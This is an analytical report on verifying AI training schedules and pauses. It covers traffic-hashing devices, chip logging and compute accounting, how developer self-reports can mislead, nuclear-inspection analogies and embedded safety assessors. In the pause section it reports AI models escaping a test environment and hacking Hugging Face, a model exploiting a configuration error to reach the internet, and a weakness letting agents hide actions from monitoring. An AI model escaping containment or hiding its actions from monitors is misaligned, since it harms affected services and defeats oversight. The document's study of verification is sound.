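#### Network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to be fitted to every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. The device calculates a hash of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier can later pick some hashes and ask for the matching data. The developer sends that data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the declared computation to check whether it gives the same output.

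The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as before. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of them.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so the developer can see exactly what the verifier receives and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that could hide information and adjusts the timing of messages, so that neither can carry a hidden code.

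The device's main limitation for checking a training run is that it can't monitor activity inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out unnoticed, but would not directly prevent the work itself. A run could continue for weeks without sending anything outside.

Random checks might also miss the outgoing transfer of the finished model. A 2-terabyte checkpoint can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. If that connection runs at full capacity all month, the checkpoint makes up about 0.006% of the traffic, and 3,200 random checks would have an 18% chance of hitting part of it, assuming records of equal size. The verifier would do better to ask about unusually large outgoing transfers first.

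As of June 2026, the device existed only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. They leave repeating the computation exactly and physically securing the building to others.

#### Logs kept by the chips

Shavit proposes recording activity inside the data centre. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the chip and hash whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each recording. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for each hash.

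Inspectors can detect a large training run by examining a small sample of chips. Shavit assumes that each chip records its weights once every ten days on average. Inspectors would then have to examine about 60 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of finding a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a stock of 10 million, they would have to examine about 6,000 a year.

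A company with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so inspectors would also have to look for signs of tampering. Many chips already in use lack the necessary features. Shavit also knows of no simple way for the firmware to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, the verifier would have to exempt some chips from logging.

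#### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine technical methods like these with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
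| Rerunning segments | Published procedures and code | Trusted clusters, tests that resist forgery |
| Testing a model's memory of its data | Experiments on models with up to 1 billion parameters | Evidence at frontier scale, a version for reinforcement learning |
| Compute accounting | Power meters, developers' own logs | Reliable predictions of utilisation and power use |
| Recording network traffic | A design | A working device, a facility to repeat the computing |
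| Logging by chips | Some security features, such as checks on start-up software | Logging firmware, hardware that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Established practice in other fields | Evidence of how often they would reveal a secret run |

### Checking that training has stopped

A claim that training has stopped is harder to check than a claim of progress, because the developer can't prove it by producing a checkpoint. OpenAI made two such claims in 2026, and both show how much verification depends on exactly what was promised.

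In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, which it had not yet released.

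OpenAI had told reporters earlier in August that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But its 18 August announcement did not give dates for the two weeks or identify the runs. Without those details, even someone with full access to OpenAI's computers could not have checked whether it kept its word.

The pause was also narrow. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued too. The two-week promise covered only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI could have pretrained a new model during that time without breaking the promise.

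#### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause at about 20 September. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but the date may be a misprint for 20 September.

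OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A forecaster relying on OpenAI's public statements would have assumed for three weeks that training was still paused. By the announcement, OpenAI had been training again for twice as long as the pause had lasted.

No outsider appears to have confirmed either pause. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, but they were looking for security weaknesses. One weakness they found could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Such a weakness would also matter when checking a pause,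 because work that escapes a developer's monitoring may be missing from the logs the developer gives a verifier.

#### Why power use need not fall

An outsider may not be able to detect a pause in training from a data centre's electricity use, which doesn't show what the chips are doing. The developer can give the chips other work the same day. Even if it leaves them idle, the change in electricity use can be small. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example drop from 2 kilowatts each to 0.6, the power used for computing falls by 7%. A quiet week for customer traffic could have a similar effect.

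OpenAI's pauses also led to new uses for its chips. In September, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The monitoring system it described in August adds computing equal to roughly 20% of that used by the model activity it monitors.

A large, sustained fall in power consumption at every site OpenAI uses would have been decent evidence of a broad shutdown. But OpenAI never promised a broad shutdown, so steady consumption would not have shown that it broke the promise it did make.

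#### Records that would settle it

To make a pause checkable, the developer would first have to list the runs the pause covers, with a start and end time for each. The developer would then give the verifier a hash of each run's latest checkpoint when the pause begins, and another soon after training resumes.

These hashes limit how much training can have taken place between them. Suppose a developer pauses a run on 20 September, resumes on 1 October and hands over the hash of a new checkpoint on 3 October. The new checkpoint should be no more than two days of training ahead of the one from the pause. If the transcript shows that it took 13 days on the declared chips, training didn't stop. If the developer claims it took two days, the verifier can rerun part of that segment to check whether the claim is plausible.

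A developer could get round this by continuing the run on a separate copy of the model and leaving the declared copy untouched. To rule that out, the verifier needs compute accounting for the whole period, based on the logs that show which job each chip was running. Even a small gap in the accounting could hide continued training. The 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would keep about 41,000 chips training throughout an 11-day pause.

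Chips that log the model weights they hold would provide a more independent check. If each chip made one recording every ten days on average, about two-thirds of the chips in a secret run would record something during an 11-day pause. If the run used 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip would have a 6.7% chance of holding evidence of it, and inspecting 44 chips would give a 95% chance of finding some. The verifier would need to repeat the inspection at every site where the developer could run the model.

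Since no such logging is in place, the best available evidence for a pause like OpenAI's would be its job logs, checkpoint hashes it handed over at the time, and interviews with the staff who ran the training. Some of the tests described above can't back up the logs, because both pauses involved reinforcement learning, where the protection against forged data doesn't work. OpenAI could still keep the logs and let a verifier examine them later, but it can no longer deposit a hash dated 20 September.

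## How evidence changes when the monitored party supplies it

Almost everything an outsider could learn about OpenAI's September pause would have to come from OpenAI. Most evidence about training runs likewise comes from the developer, and outsiders often need the developer's permission to publish what they find. Such evidence can still be useful, but how useful depends largely on what the developer would have said if the run had been late.

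### Five ways to shape a finding

A company can mislead an outsider without reporting false numbers, for example by choosing what to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of using AI to do AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff and did not adequately support it, partly because the survey was small and its questions were coarse.

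Staff can answer such a survey honestly and still be wrong. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on tasks chosen at random. The programmers afterwards estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%. Those tools are now long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how much current ones help. It does show why measured times are better evidence than staff estimates.

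A company can also define a milestone to match what it has already done. Khazna's claim about "steel structures" at Ajman may have been true under some private definition of the phrase. An outsider can prevent this only by getting the definition in writing before the deadline.

When a company chooses to report matters too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026 but covered events only up to 15 July. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August–September and a third in September–October. Anyone still relying on the August report in November was two finished training runs behind. A cut-off a month before publication is ordinary practice and isn't evidence of bad intent,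 but it makes a forecast as out of date as a deliberate delay of the same length would.

Omissions are harder to detect. Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, and METR was able to compare the two. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group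 says*).

A developer can likewise leave out unreleased models. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR including models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could make a case that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

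Finally, a company can falsify the data. This is the most dangerous option for the company, because a single repeated measurement can expose it and there is no innocent explanation. Outsiders should therefore expect selective truth more often than lies. All five methods could make a late training run look punctual:

| Method | How a late run could look on time | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
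| Choosing what to measure | The developer reports tokens processed and ignores the reinforcement learning still to come | A second measure, chosen by the outsider |
| Defining the milestone | The developer calls the end of pretraining "training complete" | A definition written down before the deadline |
| Choosing when to report | The developer publishes its progress after a good week | Reporting dates fixed in advance or drawn at random |
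| Omitting results | The developer leaves out a failed first attempt | A full list of runs, with compute accounting to show that it is complete |
| Falsifying | The developer hands over a checkpoint from a different run | Rerunning a random sample of training segments |

Rerunning segments is the most technically demanding check in the table, but it would catch only the falsified checkpoint. It would not catch a developer that uses "training" to mean only pretraining, because that developer can pass every rerun.

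### What "on schedule" is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if on time / chance of this evidence if late)

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being on time, roughly the rate SynMax found for data centre capacity due within ten months. Suppose the company says "on schedule" 95% of the time when the project is on time and 70% of the time when it is late. Its statement then multiplies the odds that the project is on time by 95/70, or about 1.36, which raises the probability from 50% to only 58%.

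An independent image is much stronger evidence than anything the monitored party supplies. If such images show progress on schedule for 90% of on-time projects and 15% of late ones, a favourable image multiplies the odds that a project is on time by 6, which raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

| Evidence | Chance if on time | Chance if late | Probability of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "on schedule" | 95% | 70% | 58% |
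| Image looks on time | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Both of these | 85.5% | 10.5% | 89% |
| Company admits a delay | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Image looks late | 10% | 85% | 11% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. When the project is on time, the company's statement is correct more often than the image. The statement is still weak evidence, because the company says nearly the same thing when the project is late. An admission of delay is almost as informative as an image, because companies that are on schedule rarely make one. Oracle's low figure for Abilene and Nebius's warning about New Jersey therefore deserved more weight than either company's reassurances would have.

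A looser definition makes the company's statement even weaker evidence. If "on schedule" can mean that one small batch of equipment will arrive in time, the company might say it in 90% of late cases instead of 70%, and the probability after hearing it would be 51%. If a precise definition and a penalty for false claims cut the 70% to 20%, the probability would rise to 83%, and the outsider would learn nearly as much from the company as from the image.

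#### Why ten reports can be one report

Suppose ten news outlets report that the project is on schedule, and all ten got this from the same press officer. The first report multiplies the odds by 1.36, which gives a probability of 58%. The other nine leave the odds unchanged, because they would carry the same quotation whether the project was on time or late. Multiplying by 1.36 for all ten reports would wrongly give about 95%.

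Interviews inside a company can fail in a similar way. If everyone on a training team gets their information from one dashboard, an assessor who interviews one engineer learns roughly what the dashboard showed. Interviewing 30 makes the assessor surer of what it showed, but adds no other evidence about whether the project is on time. For example, if the dashboard shows "on track" in 90% of on-time cases and 40% of late ones, and the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the interviews can't raise the probability of being on time above 90/130, or 69%. The assessor needs evidence that doesn't come from the dashboard, such as the checkpoints, to get past that limit.

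Sources can also be partly independent. Staff opinions and benchmark scores at one company come from different processes, so agreement between them is some evidence. But if the company selected both the staff and the scores, an assessor should give that agreement less weight than agreement between two fully independent sources.

### Three studies of self-reported data

Under Bayes' rule, how much a company's claim to be on time counts as evidence depends on how often late companies make the same claim. Nobody has measured that rate for AI developers, but economists have studied similar behaviour in polluting factories, American cities and national governments.

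In the Indian state of Gujarat, each factory chose and paid the private auditor who measured its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors partly for accuracy.

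Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. A clean report was therefore little evidence that a plant complied. Before an audit, a plant had a 41% chance of complying. Auditors reported that 93% complied, so by Bayes' rule a clean report raised that chance to at most 41/93, or 44%, even if every plant they reported as over the limit did break it.

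Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused these results, because the researchers introduced them together.

Many official air monitors in the United States run only once every six days, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) compares satellite readings of particles over the same places on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was about 1.6% lower when the monitors were running, and the gap was bigger where a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions to the schedule.

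An average gap of 1.6% is small, and it could arise without anyone tampering with a monitor. Every official reading could be accurate and the official average still be too low. A developer that knows which day an assessor will examine its systems has the same opportunity to behave differently that day.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official economic growth figures, which no outsider audits, with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Light is only a rough guide to an economy, but governments have little reason to fake it. For the same increase in light, authoritarian countries reported more growth than democracies did. Martínez estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, which would turn true growth of 3% into a reported 4%.

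The pattern remained when Martínez tested many other explanations, such as that dictatorships rely on different industries, which could change how light relates to growth. He also found that the exaggeration followed governments' incentives, with less sign of it while countries were still poor enough to qualify for cheap World Bank loans, when high growth figures could cost them money.

All three studies needed a measurement that the monitored party didn't control. At a data centre, heat and grid power can serve the same purpose as the night lights. For a training run, the closest equivalent is independent testing of released models, which provides no information about unreleased ones.

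### How nuclear inspectors use the operator's records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to work with records and instruments that belong to the party it is checking. Its inspectors verify that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but plant operators do the everyday weighing and bookkeeping. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement requires each country to run its own accounting system and requires the agency to verify the results with independent measurements.

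The basic test is a subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − shipments − measured final stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 520 kg. If the operator then measures 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. That could be a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or theft, so inspectors compare the gap with the error they would expect from the instruments. Compute accounting applies the same method to chip-hours.

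A dishonest operator could make the accounts balance by inventing the figure for the final stock. Inspectors therefore pick items at random, weigh them and measure their radiation with the agency's equipment, and send some samples to the agency's laboratories. They also examine the differences between the operator's figures and their own. Honest errors should fall on both sides of zero. A long series of differences in the same direction is suspicious, even if each is too small to matter.

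Sometimes inspectors have to use the operator's instruments, because a large plant may have only one suitable scale or tank gauge. They can test a scale with reference weights they trust, watch the operator calibrate it, and then seal it themselves. When both sides need a sensor's readings, the agency can put the sensor in a tamper-evident case and have the data digitally signed before it reaches the operator's computers. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

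At some plants, operators must also declare shipments and receipts to a locked electronic "mailbox" before they know whether an inspector is coming. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random days and compare the entries with what they find. This removes the opportunity Zou found in American cities, and it works much like handing over a checkpoint's hash before the verifier chooses what to test.

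Material accounts alone can't rule out a diversion of plutonium at a large plant. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 0.5% amounts to 40 kg. Inspectors therefore also have to rely on cameras and seals.

An AI verifier would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector in two respects. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a mass of plutonium, but a count of chip-hours doesn't show whether they went into training a new model or serving an old one. Nuclear inspectors also have a legal right of entry under agreements signed by governments, which an AI verifier would lack. As in nuclear inspections, the operator would still commit to its figures before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

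### Which remedies carry over

Fixing definitions in advance carries over best because it takes little effort, reveals no trade secrets, and works as well with one company as with 473. For example, a developer could publish one sentence defining the end of a training run without disclosing anything about how it trains.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the measurements, should be easier for AI models in one way than they were for factories in Gujarat, because a saved checkpoint gives nearly the same test results a year later, while chimney smoke is gone by the next day. Access is harder, because a second AI assessor would need the developer to open its systems again, whereas a technician could repeat a factory reading with a portable instrument.

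Random assignment of auditors works less well for frontier AI than for Gujarat's hundreds of plants and many auditors, because only a few companies train the largest models and only a few organisations can assess them. If the draw were among four assessors, the developer would have a fair idea of who was coming. Assessors can still usefully choose at random which checkpoints, dates or employees to examine.

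Pooled payment stops an auditor's fee from depending on a favourable report. METR goes further by relying on donations and taking no payment for its assessments. But KSL's report notes that AI companies have given METR access and free use of their models, which it uses in its research. An assessor that can't work without a company's cooperation might be lenient to keep its access, and pooling payments doesn't fix that. To be independent, the assessor needs a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

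Some statistical checks also don't work when there are few firms. With hundreds of plants, a researcher can see readings cluster just below a limit. Five or six developers are too few to show such a pattern, so a suspicious figure from one of them could always be a coincidence.

Trade secrets are the biggest obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead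 of examining its evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a further dispute over the terms for later assessments.

Verification is still possible when some of the evidence is secret. Nuclear inspectors also keep operators' commercial information confidential, and governments rely on their conclusions. But the inspectors work for an agency that answers to its member states, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation.

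### Research led by Claude, and a research intern

AI developers now publish figures for how much of their research AI does. Forecasters want these figures because faster research could bring training runs and releases forward. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, based on August data, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

This index depends heavily on what "leads" means and on what the percentage counts. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks and each takes an hour, while the 74 led by people take ten hours each. Claude's share could accurately be reported as 26% by task or about 3% by time.

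Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model that credits Claude with too much of the work would inflate the index. The February figure is some evidence against this, because a rater that often mistook people's work for Claude's could hardly have produced a share under 1%. That holds only if Anthropic rated both months with the same model and instructions. An outsider could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's answers. With 400 items, the margin of error on the 26% figure would be about 4 percentage points.

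METR's assessment partly checks the broader claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at around 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's own estimate is better supported, but Anthropic supplied the data behind it, including the benchmark index. METR also didn't set out to confirm the 26% figure.

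In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI set the deadline, defined the milestone, took the measurements and announced the result. That doesn't make the claim false. But Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether a system that needs this much help counts as an intern depends on the definition, and human interns need help too. If OpenAI had published a set of tasks and a pass mark in October 2025, an outsider could have scored the claim. An outsider can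 still score OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, if OpenAI publishes the test beforehand.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released a more precise series. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity:

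log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, as is usual, each score converts into a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the correct token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
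|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing "groundbreaking results" in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure and to stay within them until they can monitor their models better. He did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

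The choice of test text matters a great deal. OpenAI tested the models on its own internal code, which outsiders can't download. Pachocki says these are the numbers OpenAI relies on most, but concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of its oldest models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. An assessor would want to confirm this, because if newer training data included later copies of the same code, the scores would improve without the models getting better at anything else.

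Changes in how models split text into tokens can also distort the series. Suppose one model divides a file into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.90, and another divides it into 300 tokens with an average of 0.75. The second looks much better, but the total is 225 in both cases, so they predict the file equally well. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the series may not correct for this. Dividing the total by the file's size instead of the number of tokens would remove the problem. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI would have to release more data to settle the matter.

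Perplexity also leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. On Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. Someone tracking OpenAI's progress by perplexity alone would have concluded that very little happened in those years.

Checking one of these scores would take little compute. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with a trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process a test of 10 million tokens. One H100 would take about 19 hours to do this with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. An assessor with the checkpoints, the test text and a few dozen chips could recalculate the whole series in a day or two, using a negligible fraction of the compute used for training.

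Developers' incentives would change if they adopted Pachocki's limits. A low perplexity score is good publicity today, but a developer close to the limit would benefit from a higher one, and could get it by choosing a harder test text or by moving its improvements into post-training. Unaudited scores might start to cluster just above the agreed limit, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just below the legal limit.

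### The case for publishing unaudited figures

OpenAI's series is still useful because a constant bias would affect its level but not its trend. If every score is too low by 0.05, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is still 0.23. The trend would be wrong if the bias changed over time, as it might with the new way of splitting text, but outsiders can raise that objection only because OpenAI published the numbers.

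Publication also creates a record that the company can't quietly revise. If OpenAI later gives a different score for GPT-4, anyone can ask why. An assessor who gets access next year can recalculate the scores and question any difference, so a developer that expects such a check has a reason to be careful now.

Other companies may follow. Microsoft soon afterwards reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, split into tokens the same way. The two companies' numbers are therefore directly comparable, although each company tested its own models. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to make the comparison, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects comparisons with other developers to need different test texts and a different unit.

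Anthropic has not published equivalent scores. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI's release shows such scores can't be very commercially sensitive. That goes a little too far, since Pachocki acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But McCandlish's worry about handing out a roadmap applies much more to methods than to scores, because a competitor that learns a model scored 0.76 doesn't learn how to build it.

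Securities law is a more practical obstacle. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public, is in a quiet period until 14 December, and that investors could ask why a newly published figure was missing from its share prospectus. Anthropic also stated in the prospectus that its call to pace AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors, at least, have no promised schedule to check.

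The most useful addition for checking schedules would be the date each model's pretraining ended. OpenAI could publish that date with the model's score, and hand over a hash of the checkpoint on the day pretraining ends. The score and the date would at first be OpenAI's own claims, but an assessor could later recalculate the score from the same checkpoint and use the hash to check the date.

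## Embedded assessors and legal reporting duties

An assessor can check the date of a checkpoint only if the developer grants access or a law compels it. In autumn 2026 several AI companies agreed to give assessors access after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved, so the agreements focus on model behaviour. Lawmakers have mostly worried about the same risks and have asked developers for very few dates.

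### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase, "employee-like access". An engineer on a training team can normally look up when a job started, whether it crashed and what colleagues have written about it. An assessor with the same access could check most claims about a declared run's progress.

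In late September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is voluntary and one page long, and Reuters reports that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep this promise without giving its auditor access to training logs.

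In September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. OpenAI got further, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models, checkpoints and training records; approved staff | The public, in two reports |
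| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | That run's checkpoints, samples of the model's attempts, and monitoring records | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of models after post-training | Internal records as the work requires | The public, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and signals recorded during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

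OpenAI can redact confidential information from all the published findings. It has provisionally agreed to let METR run a second assessment, of its monitoring system.

None of the four agreements covers training schedules, total compute use or pauses. This fits the definition in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which limits third-party assessments to claims about safety-related capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI hired the assessors to find out whether its models are safe, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not verifying its training schedules.

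METR could still learn a lot about the training timeline. If the reinforcement learning run is still going, two checkpoints sampled a month apart would show METR how far the run had progressed in that month. But METR has no instruction to report this, and OpenAI could treat it as confidential. Access to one run also isn't enough to account for all of OpenAI's compute, so METR could not tell whether OpenAI was training something else on other chips.

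The assessors also differ in how independent they are. METR takes no payment for its assessments, whereas Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* relays a report that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times the valuation Goodfire announced in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the results, and outsiders shouldn't treat the arrangement as an independent check.

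### How far this is from an employee's access

Apollo has published more about its terms than the other assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that they get relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, and can put questions to intermediate checkpoints. Their access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

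The restrictions on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

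Staff's internal messages might be the most useful record for someone checking a training schedule. A team whose run has crashed will probably discuss it there within minutes, and staff don't write these messages to impress an assessor. Limiting an assessor to a list of approved colleagues makes it easier for a company to steer them towards people who know only the official version.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt. Outsiders have far better access than they had a year earlier, though not the access Altman promised in September.

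Before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio doesn't report why the three were dismissed, so the dismissals alone are weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions. Korbak's criticism of the terms is easier to assess because Apollo's published conditions support it.

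### Who controls the report

In October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". According to the two people, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in its talks with some evaluators.

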